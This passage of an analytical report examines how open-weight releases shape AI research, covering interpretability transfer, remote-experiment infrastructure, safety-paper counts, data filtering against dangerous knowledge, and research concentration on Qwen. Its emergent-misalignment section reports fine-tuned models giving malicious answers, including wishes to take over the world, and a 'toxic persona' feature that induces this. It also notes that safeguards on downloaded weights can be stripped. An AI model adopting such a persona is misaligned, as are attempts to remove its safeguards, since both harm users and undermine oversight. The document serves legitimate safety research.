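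The difference between Pythia and Llama suggests that size is not the main obstacle to transfer. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share some of their weights to save memory. He switched off heads one by one, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80 per cent of its performance on a task.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
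|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling a fact | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The two families differ from each other far more than small models differ from large ones. Most leading models now use some form of weight sharing, according to Venkatesh, so they may be easier to analyse than people assume. For the same reason, findings about Pythia's internals may apply poorly to them.

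These numbers warrant caution. Because Qwen's heads share weights, removing one shared part disables six or seven heads at once, which makes a circuit look more concentrated. For names and facts, the decisive part in both larger Qwen models is in the first layer. Every later layer depends on that one, so removing the part might disrupt the model generally without revealing a circuit for the task. Venkatesh's controls do not rule this out, because they removed heads in other layers. He acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for behaviour such as deception.

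Methods and broad patterns seem to transfer between models better than detailed maps of particular attention heads. In the Chinchilla study, the standard techniques still worked at 70 billion parameters, although the researchers only partly understood the components they found. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that training milestones followed a similar pattern across models, with some differences in timing. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that frontier models will need their own analyses because their data and designs differ.

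The argument became public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a post suggesting that language models may be easier to understand than researchers had believed. Part of his evidence came from Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons had seemed to respond to both cars and cats, but he found that it was responding to a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. That figure is hard to verify, but a result about one neuron in an old image model is weak evidence about a current language model.

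### Experiments on someone else's server

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two connected systems to narrow the gap. NNsight is free software for writing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs them on large models. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to establish NDIF.

1. The researcher writes it on her own computer, specifying which activations to read, what to change and which results to keep.
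2. NNsight turns it into a graph, a list of operations that records where each one reads from the model and where it writes back.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. The server runs the model and carries out her operations between the model's own. A change can affect only later steps, so the graph may not contain loops.
5. The server returns the results she asked to keep.

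To try the "truth" experiment on a remote model, a researcher adds one short instruction to her code. Many researchers can share a single loaded copy, whereas on an ordinary university cluster each would have to load and manage their own. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama 3.1 405B, which hardly any academic group could run on its own.

The service lowers the cost of studying large open models but doesn't give researchers access to closed ones, because it hosts only models whose weights are public. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, but NNsight lets users read and change almost anything, including the weights, so the developer would have to restrict what users could save to keep the weights secret. The engineering is getting easier. *OrigaMI* lets users read and change activations within software that serves many users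 at high speed, and *Undercurrent* (2026), which is narrower, runs finished probes on a model while it answers live requests.

NDIF says that more than 100 universities and laboratories are involved and its work has over 1,000 research citations. But a paper can cite that work without running an experiment on a large model, and researchers who did run one might have used a model larger than GPT-2 even without NDIF. Repeating the survey of 184 papers on more recent work, and comparing groups that used NDIF with those that did not, would show whether cheaper access has moved researchers to larger models.

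## Safety research: problems made accessible and problems created

Interpretability is the largest part of safety research at the leading machine-learning conferences, and safety research has grown much faster than the conferences. A 2026 count put the number of AI safety papers at 2,328, out of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
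|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers rose by 696. If safety had kept its 2022 share, conference growth would have added about 70, so the other 626 or so reflect a shift toward safety research. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so leaving NeurIPS out of the 2026 figures probably changes that year's safety percentage little.

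The compilers had a language model classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. These classes overlap, and a researcher who starts using the word "safety" in abstracts may be counted under safety without changing subject. A wider definition of safety also gives a much higher share of safety papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted safety and reliability together and found that they made up 1,178 of 9,439 papers (12 per cent) on generative AI from five companies and six American universities.

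*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition of safety research. It finds that the number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023 but that they made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Those figures stop before most of the rise at the three conferences, so the two counts don't conflict.

The conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The count found only five papers on model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built from citations instead. Its compiler began with about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out those on safety. The database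 contains close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 in the conference count for the same years, but it favours subjects that were in the original list.

### Which safety questions need weights

The count does not record whether a paper needed a model's weights. The grouping below is this report's own rough one, based on the names of the 17 subfields without checking individual papers.

| Access the work usually needs | Subfields | Papers | Share |
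|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Interpretability (657), alignment training (457), model organisms (5) | 1,119 | 48% |
| Weights for some methods, an API for others | Adversarial robustness (298), safeguards (199), monitoring (53) | 550 | 24% |
| Often only an API | Red-teaming (286), scalable oversight (164), dangerous-capability evaluations (55), multi-agent safety (45), scheming and deception (34), control (9), biological risk (3), AI welfare (2) | 598 | 26% |
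| No model | Agent foundations (27), policy (26), strategy (8) | 61 | 3% |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers can do much of both by sending prompts. In the first row, interpretability and alignment training together make up 48 per cent of the safety papers.

That figure overstates how much safety research depends on open releases. A company's staff can train its closed models, and academics can train small networks. Some alignment training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice and no longer specific to safety.

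Weights are also of little help in studying how people use AI products. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Outsiders studying these areas need records of real conversations and failures, which companies rarely share.

### Did open weights cause the rise?

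Safety's share nearly tripled in 2024, the first year in which ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could all include work begun after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Only NeurIPS could include such work in 2023, because ICLR closes submissions in the autumn and ICML in the winter. The timing is consistent with an effect from LLaMA, but also with one from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Most of the growth also came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check had one. Papers without such a link therefore rose from 4 to 804. The dedicated field was growing too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time technical staff, more than the 484 an earlier model had predicted. Newcomers responded strongly when engineered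 mice and satellite images became easier to get, so open weights could explain the growth from outside. ChatGPT could also explain it, since anyone with an account can test a chatbot. The 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, and the compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links.

ETO's *AI safety* reports that the number of safety articles with an American author rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the number with a Chinese author rose by 365 per cent. This difference may reflect the release of open weights, which should help most in places far from the leading closed laboratories. However, Chinese research on AI may have been growing faster in every subject, and these figures do not account for that.

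The early years count against open weights as the main cause. GPT-2 had been fully open since 2019, yet safety's share stayed at or below 1 per cent until 2023. GPT-2 may have been too weak to worry about. It was also not trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so researchers could not use it to study how a chatbot's refusals work. Llama 2 came in a version trained to do both. If this explains the delay, the model's abilities mattered as much as access to its weights.

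Other causes were at work at about the same time. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the number of articles on large language models grew by 886 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and some researchers drawn to the subject would have taken up safety whether or not model weights were open. Public concern also brought in money. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts funding for AI governance at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, but that money went mainly to policy work. Direct grants for technical research cannot explain most of the conference papers either, because the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, is credited in only 120 of them.

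A better test would compare subfields that need weights with those that can use an API. If open weights drove the rise, the first group should have grown faster after 2023. The evidence so far is mixed. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest subfield in 2023, but robustness work often needs weights too, and researchers had been training their own image classifiers for it for years. Meanwhile, papers on dangerous capabilities and on scheming grew from almost nothing, and an API is enough for many of them. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the ratio between the two groups for each year. I suspect that the arrival of capable chatbots started the rise in interpretability and alignment training, and that open models made it larger.

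### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it in GPT-4o without access to the model's weights, and also found it, usually in a weaker form, in open models.

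Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20 per cent in the first results came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. They wrote a new test of 240 unfinished sentences and ran it on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

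GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three more open models became misaligned in one of the two runs, including the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is just as large. Larger models were more susceptible overall, although this correlation includes GPT-4o, whose size Schreiber and Goldstein took from an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published it.

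Open weights also let the researchers see when misalignment began. They saved a copy of each open model every five training steps and tested the copies. The models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. The researchers could not obtain such copies of GPT-4o, so they tried a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment but could not show when it had appeared.

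OpenAI published the first detailed look inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones to see whether the behaviour changed. Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", could make the original model misaligned and suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the feature experiments on GPT-4o.

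A university team in Bonn then repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and analysed their internals with sparse autoencoders that others had already published, including the two Gemma Scope sets. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned. In one Gemma model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent without any harmful fine-tuning. That feature was exceptional, as only a fifth of the features the team selected caused any misalignment when strengthened, though randomly chosen features almost never did.

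They also investigated where these features come from, which the OpenAI study had left open. They searched a million web pages for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the text therefore seems to matter as well as its subject. Because these models' training data is not public, the team had to search an open collection and cannot know how closely it resembles what the developers used.

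The two university studies got different results for small models. Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment in all four of their models, which had at most 27 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only above 200 billion. The most likely reasons are that bad advice has a stronger effect than insecure code and that the Bonn team used the original eight questions. Because both groups worked on public weights, a third group can check these explanations by running both tests on the same models.

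Other groups have gone on to study questions that require access to a model's internals. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that editing the weights after training failed to remove the tendency. Intervening during training worked, but the model lost some of its abilities.

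Open weights let researchers outside OpenAI move from asking whether emergent misalignment happens to asking when and why, and check whether the answer held for other developers' models. Researchers did not need open weights to discover the effect, and OpenAI would probably have investigated its cause anyway. But open weights may soon matter for discovery too, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Outsiders will no longer be able to use it to make similar findings on the company's newest models.

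### Questions that exist because of release

Publishing weights creates some safety problems and makes others much more pressing, though emergent misalignment would be a problem even if every model were closed. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, ban users and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. None of these measures works on a copy someone else has downloaded. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with a model's weights can remove its existing safeguards with modest effort.

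*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems of this kind. They concern choosing training data, training models so that their safeguards last, testing what a model could do after someone modifies it, releasing models in stages, and tracing modified copies back to the original. Casper and colleagues describe research on these subjects as limited. The conference count cannot show how much of this research exists, because its 199 papers on safeguards also cover protections for closed models.

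One problem that release creates is tracing how people use a model. A company that serves a closed model has a record of its use, even if it seldom shares that record. Once people run and modify their own copies, no complete record exists. Release can therefore make a model's effects on the world harder to study, even while it helps researchers study the model's internals.

The most developed of these lines of work tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They filtered the text in two stages:

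1. A program searched each document for terms on a list and passed it if it contained fewer than two.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and about as well as before on everything else. This held through further training on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on those subjects, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

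A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only a small part of what an attacker would need, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole areas of science but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Nobody knows whether filtering could separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both draw on the same knowledge.

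Later work has extended data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge at intervals during its original training, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. A one-billion-parameter model treated this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to regain the knowledge as one trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models trained on protein sequences, which developers usually release openly. Removing viral proteins from the data made all but the smallest models worse at handling such proteins but no worse at handling others.

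All three teams trained their own models, so their experiments required computing power, public data and published model designs, but not the release of a leading model. Open models did help as tools. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.3 to draw up their list of terms. But open releases contributed mainly by creating the problem that motivated the work, whereas in interpretability research they provide the models to be studied.

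### A benefit or a cost?

Papers on durable safeguards raise the share of safety research in any count of papers, but that increase should not be credited to open release as a benefit. Even if the research is excellent, it addresses a problem that open release created, and it would have been better not to need it.

We can set out the reasoning more exactly. Let *H* be the harm that open releases would cause if nobody studied safeguards for them, and *r* the share of that harm that the research prevents. Let *S* be the value of the findings for other purposes, and *C* the value of the work the same researchers would otherwise have done. Then, leaving aside all other benefits of release,

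contribution of the created problem = *S* − (1 − *r*) × *H* − *C*

Even if the research prevents all the harm (*r* = 1), the result is only *S* − *C*. Preventing harm that a release made possible cancels a loss, so it can't also count as a gain. The created problem is a net benefit only if the findings are useful enough elsewhere.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a closed model's training data and let the model look up that knowledge only for users the company trusts. Filtering would also offer some protection if someone stole the model's weights. The team also released its *Deep Ignorance* models, which let others study how removing a subject from the training data changes a model's internal workings. Few existing models suit that question, because developers rarely publish pairs that differ only in their data.

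*C* is probably large as well. The people best able to work on durable safeguards are already safety researchers, and they could have spent that time on problems that open and closed models share. Timing also keeps *r* low for the models that prompted the research, because developers have to filter data before training and can't use the method to repair weights that are already public.

Once several capable open models exist, researchers need durable safeguards whether or not another developer releases another model. This need comes mainly from the general practice of open release and from the first models to reach each new level of ability. A developer that releases a model much like existing ones creates little new work for safety researchers, and also gives them little that they could not already study.

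Developers also leave much of this work to others. Casper and colleagues note that private firms have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. They read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, though often in a sentence or two, and only the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of what the model could do after harmful modification. None described training meant to make safeguards last. Firms may do more than they report, but much of the published research comes from universities, non-profits and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*.

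This appears to be changing. The Chinese developer Z.AI mentioned none of these safeguards in its 2025 report on GLM-4.5. In November 2026, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published guidelines for managing the risks of open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines draw on the research described here and call data filtering one of the most durable defences available.

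## Why work gathers on a few small models

The Bonn team that studied emergent misalignment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models could use sparse autoencoders that other groups had already published. With a less popular model, it would have had to train its own. The chance to skip such work attracts researchers to models that already have many users. A release can therefore bring more people into a field and still leave the field's findings based on fewer models.

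Suppose 100 researchers divide evenly among ten models. One of the ten then becomes free to download, and 300 newcomers choose it. Nobody has left the other nine models, but their share of all researchers has dropped from 90 to 22.5 per cent. Economists often summarise concentration with a formula like this:

effective number of models = 1 ÷ sum of squared shares

The result is 10 before the release and about 1.6 afterwards. This drop matters only if different models would give different answers to the question being studied, because researchers may then mistake a fact about one model for a fact about language models in general.

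### What keeps a popular model popular

A researcher who reports that a new training method raised a model's mathematics score by five points has to show that older methods raised it less. She can compare her result with other groups' published scores if they used the same model, but if she picks an unusual one, she has to run every rival method herself.

Those runs take a lot of computing time even on small models. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Each run took about three hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, so all eight used roughly 170 to 220 processor-hours. Larger models also need more memory, and training a model takes more memory than holding its weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a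 good consumer graphics card, while those of a model with 70 billion take up 140 gigabytes and need several data-centre processors.

Reviewers add to the pressure to use the same few models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, warn that reviewers who expect results on the newest models can keep otherwise sound work from being published. They suggest that a reviewer who asks for a larger or paid model should show that the paper's claim cannot be judged without it. Researchers who want to avoid such requests will probably choose models that reviewers already know.

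### Which models language researchers use

Dong and colleagues measured this concentration in 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026. The papers come from the ACL Anthology, an open archive of research on language processing. The team used an open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, to list the models run in each paper, excluding those only cited. They checked 425 of the listed names by hand, in 100 papers, and found 94.6 per cent accurate. This check could not reveal models that Gemma had missed, but the team repeated the whole extraction with a second open model, and the results agreed 96.7 per cent of the time.

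Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6 per cent used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8 per cent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many used both. The table shows how often the leading developers appear in each category.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using at least one | 22,883 | 20,575 |
| Most-used developer | Meta, 66% | OpenAI, 95% |
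| Second | Alibaba, 38% | Google, 23% |
| Third | Mistral, 23% | Anthropic, 16% |

Research on closed models is clearly more concentrated than research on open ones. The 95 per cent figure slightly overstates OpenAI's share of closed-model research, because the total leaves out papers that used only other companies' closed models. Even if none of the 1,716 papers that used those models were already in the total, OpenAI's share would still be 88 per cent. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of what the field knows about language models is really knowledge of one company's products, including their cultural leanings and safety filters.

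Of the papers that used open models, 15,126 used one from Meta and 8,788 used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a typical paper in this group ran three open models, and the average was 4.6. These totals cover several years, so Meta may since have lost its lead. In Dunivin's more recent figures, Qwen had reached 22 per cent of papers that relied on a single model family.

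Researchers also tend to use models of a similar size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44 per cent of all mentions of open models whose size is known, and the median size is 8 billion. A total of 12,198 papers used a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4,605 that used a 70-billion one. This can narrow the problems they study, because some behaviour is rare or absent in small models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, for example, insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in very large open models, which few university groups could have trained.

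Dong and colleagues did not record what each paper was about or what it used its models for, so their figures show that researchers use the same models, but not whether they have also come to study the same questions.

### Institutions and countries

As research gathered on a few models, their use spread to more institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this spread with the Gini index, which is 0 when all publishing institutions account for equal shares of a model type's use and approaches 1 when one institution accounts for all of it. For open models with up to 10 billion parameters, the index fell from at least 0.95 when they first appeared to 0.82–0.83 in 2026. For BERT and similar older models, which run on modest hardware, it has stayed near 0.81 since 2018. In practice, small open models have become almost as widely available as BERT, but the index for open models above 70 billion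 parameters is still 0.90.

The index for closed models fell just as far, from 0.98 in 2021 to the same level as small open models, so open release may not explain this spread. OpenAI accounts apparently drew in new institutions about as well as free weights did, at least for publishing papers on language processing.

Differences between countries are larger. Since 2023, 74 per cent of papers from Hong Kong and 68 per cent from China have used an open-weight language model, compared with 34 per cent from France and 23 per cent from Brazil. In 14 of the 20 countries and regions that publish most, researchers still used BERT-era models more than either kind of newer model.

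Richer countries used open models more. In 2025, a country whose open-model share was ten percentage points higher than another's had, on average, 32 per cent higher income per head. The difference was 33 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. By contrast, a country with a ten-point higher share for BERT-era models had, on average, 26 per cent lower income per head in 2025. Free weights still require computers to run them, which may be why the poorest countries have been slowest to switch.

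For closed models, the association was weaker in 2025, at 14 per cent, and not statistically significant. Dong and colleagues consider this consistent with APIs needing no local hardware. But in 2024 the figure for closed models was 27 per cent, higher than for open ones, so the contrast is not stable from year to year. These are all correlations, and rich countries also have larger universities and more foreign collaborators. One well-equipped partner can supply the computing power for a whole team.

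### Closed models that disappear

Researchers who rely on a closed model risk losing access to it. Of the papers that used closed models from the three companies, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that its developer had deprecated by 24 June 2026, meaning it had announced the version's retirement. Many deprecated versions still worked, but 34.3 per cent of the papers used at least one version that had been shut down by then, and in 1,348 papers every closed model from these companies had been shut down.

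The share is probably well above a third by now. OpenAI had scheduled several models to shut down on 23 October, including the remaining versions of GPT-4, the most-used closed model in the archive, with 6,513 papers. Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 to shut down on 16 October. OpenAI's first GPT-5 version is due to shut down on 11 December, only 16 months after its release.

Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they could not match more than a quarter of the mentions of closed models to a dated version. Other errors may make the figures too high. Only 14 per cent of mentions give an exact version, and when a paper names only a model family, they use the family's retirement date. But by July 2026, OpenAI had deprecated the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and not the August version, so it is unclear whether a paper that says only "GPT-4o" used a deprecated version.

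When a model is retired, other researchers can no longer rerun the experiments that used it, although the published results may still be correct. Dong and colleagues cite a study that tried to reproduce 85 software-engineering papers based on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them, partly because some model versions had been retired. Dong and colleagues want researchers to report a model's exact version, its retirement date if known, and what others can do after it is retired, such as consult saved outputs or use a named open model.

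A downloaded copy doesn't expire, so each time a company retires a closed model, researchers have another reason to build on an open one. At the three main language-processing conferences, the share of papers using open models rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 88 per cent in 2026, while the share using closed models rose from 33 to 65 per cent. At least 53 per cent of the 2026 papers must therefore have used both, so most of these researchers seem to have added open models without giving up closed ones.

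### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Reasoning training with Qwen is the best-documented case of a line of research relying on one open model family. By mid-2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had become the usual starting point for researchers who wanted to improve on DeepSeek's training method. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers that drew their conclusions mainly or entirely from Qwen models.

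Researchers trained a model with correct rewards and then with deliberately bad ones. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1 points, and random rewards added 21.4. The team repeated the experiment on other models, ten in all, with five kinds of reward. The bad rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo and sometimes made them worse.

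Two recently published training methods worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for other model families. One rewards the model for giving its own most common answer, and the other trains on a single problem. A reader of the original papers would reasonably have thought that both methods were general.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python programs in its answers. It did so in 65 per cent of them, though it could not run the programs, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with bad rewards raised the frequency to around 90 per cent or more. To test whether the tendency mattered, the researchers made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8 to 15.2 per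 cent.

Random rewards might strengthen a model's existing habit because the training software limits each update in proportion to the probability a word already has. Likely words therefore have more room to become likelier. On this account, the strengthening comes entirely from the limit, not from the rewards.

### Memorised answers or existing skill

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that Qwen had been trained on the test problems and could complete many of them word for word. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 AIME.

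Shao and colleagues' own scores fit this. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 competition by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these differences are imprecise.

Part of the apparent gain also came from starting scores that were too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made Qwen's base models perform much worse, and that much of the improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the untrained model gets with ordinary prompting.

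The rival explanation is that bad rewards bring out a skill the model already has, whether or not it has seen the test. To tell the two explanations apart, a different team (Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Mirage or Method?*, 2025) looked for tasks that models were already fairly good at but had not memorised. One was a puzzle set called Operation. When given most of a puzzle, neither Qwen nor Llama could ever reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

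| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | Llama 3.1 8B, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 26.4 | 60.8 | 70.0 |

Memorised answers cannot explain why bad rewards helped both models on Operation. The support is uneven, though, because rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores by three to four points on another set of puzzles they were supposedly good at. Correct rewards worked best on every test.

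Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also reject memorisation as a full explanation, along with the limit on updates. They found that the limit almost never took effect when they trained Qwen with random rewards, and that the model often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent before its training broke down. But the paper acknowledges that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so this result can't rule out memorisation. Better evidence comes from a smaller Qwen model, which had probably been exposed to the test as well but gained less, so exposure to the answers is evidently not enough.

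They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If a model writes a group of answers to one problem, then on average

damage = correct answers × wrong answers ÷ size of the group

For a group of 16, the damage is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are right, so the theory needs a further argument about which kind of mistake dominates. The theory also accounts more readily for a strong model's smaller loss from random rewards than for any gain.

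The most informative later experiment used OLMo 2 instead of Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two published copies of the model saved during its training. One came from the end of general training, and the other from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Mao and colleagues trained both copies on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on newly generated mathematics problems that the copies could not have memorised. When the answers came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one only 2.9.

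Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each copy had already learned. The size of the effect is less certain because individual runs varied widely. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average, but one run climbed from 13.5 to 80 per cent, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

Memorisation is a good reason to distrust Qwen's scores on MATH-500, but it cannot fully explain Qwen's gains from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still defends a version of the memorisation account, in which bad rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On either view, random rewards teach the model nothing new, and a researcher who tested only Qwen would have overestimated the training method.

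### What researchers did about it

Shao et al. and Wu et al. both advised testing new methods on several model families. Shao et al. state in the abstract of their February 2026 revision that large gains on Qwen can occur without any real improvement in ability.

Yin and colleagues, a later group, responded by adding the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions to their tests and checking the models' wrong answers on MATH-500 to see whether the gains came from better reasoning or just better formatting. They also repeated their method on a Llama model, but they put those results in an appendix, and their main experiments still used two Qwen models. One study can't show how common this response is. Counting the model families in papers on reasoning training before and after July 2025 would show whether the warning changed which models researchers used.

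The choice of model family also affects the answers to practical questions, such as how carefully a developer needs to check the program that assigns rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for some training questions. With 40 per cent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed. Someone who had worked only with Qwen would conclude that sloppy checking does little harm.

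### The benefits of a shared model

Concentration on a few models helped create this error, but also helped researchers find it. Wu and colleagues published their analysis about a month after Shao and colleagues' first report, and *Mirage or Method?* followed in August. They could move quickly because they had the same weights, the same test and a published training recipe, so they could rule out a different model as the cause of a different result. One discovery about Qwen also gave readers reason to be cautious about many papers at once. If ten groups had each used a different model, any flaws would have been easier to contain but probably harder to notice.

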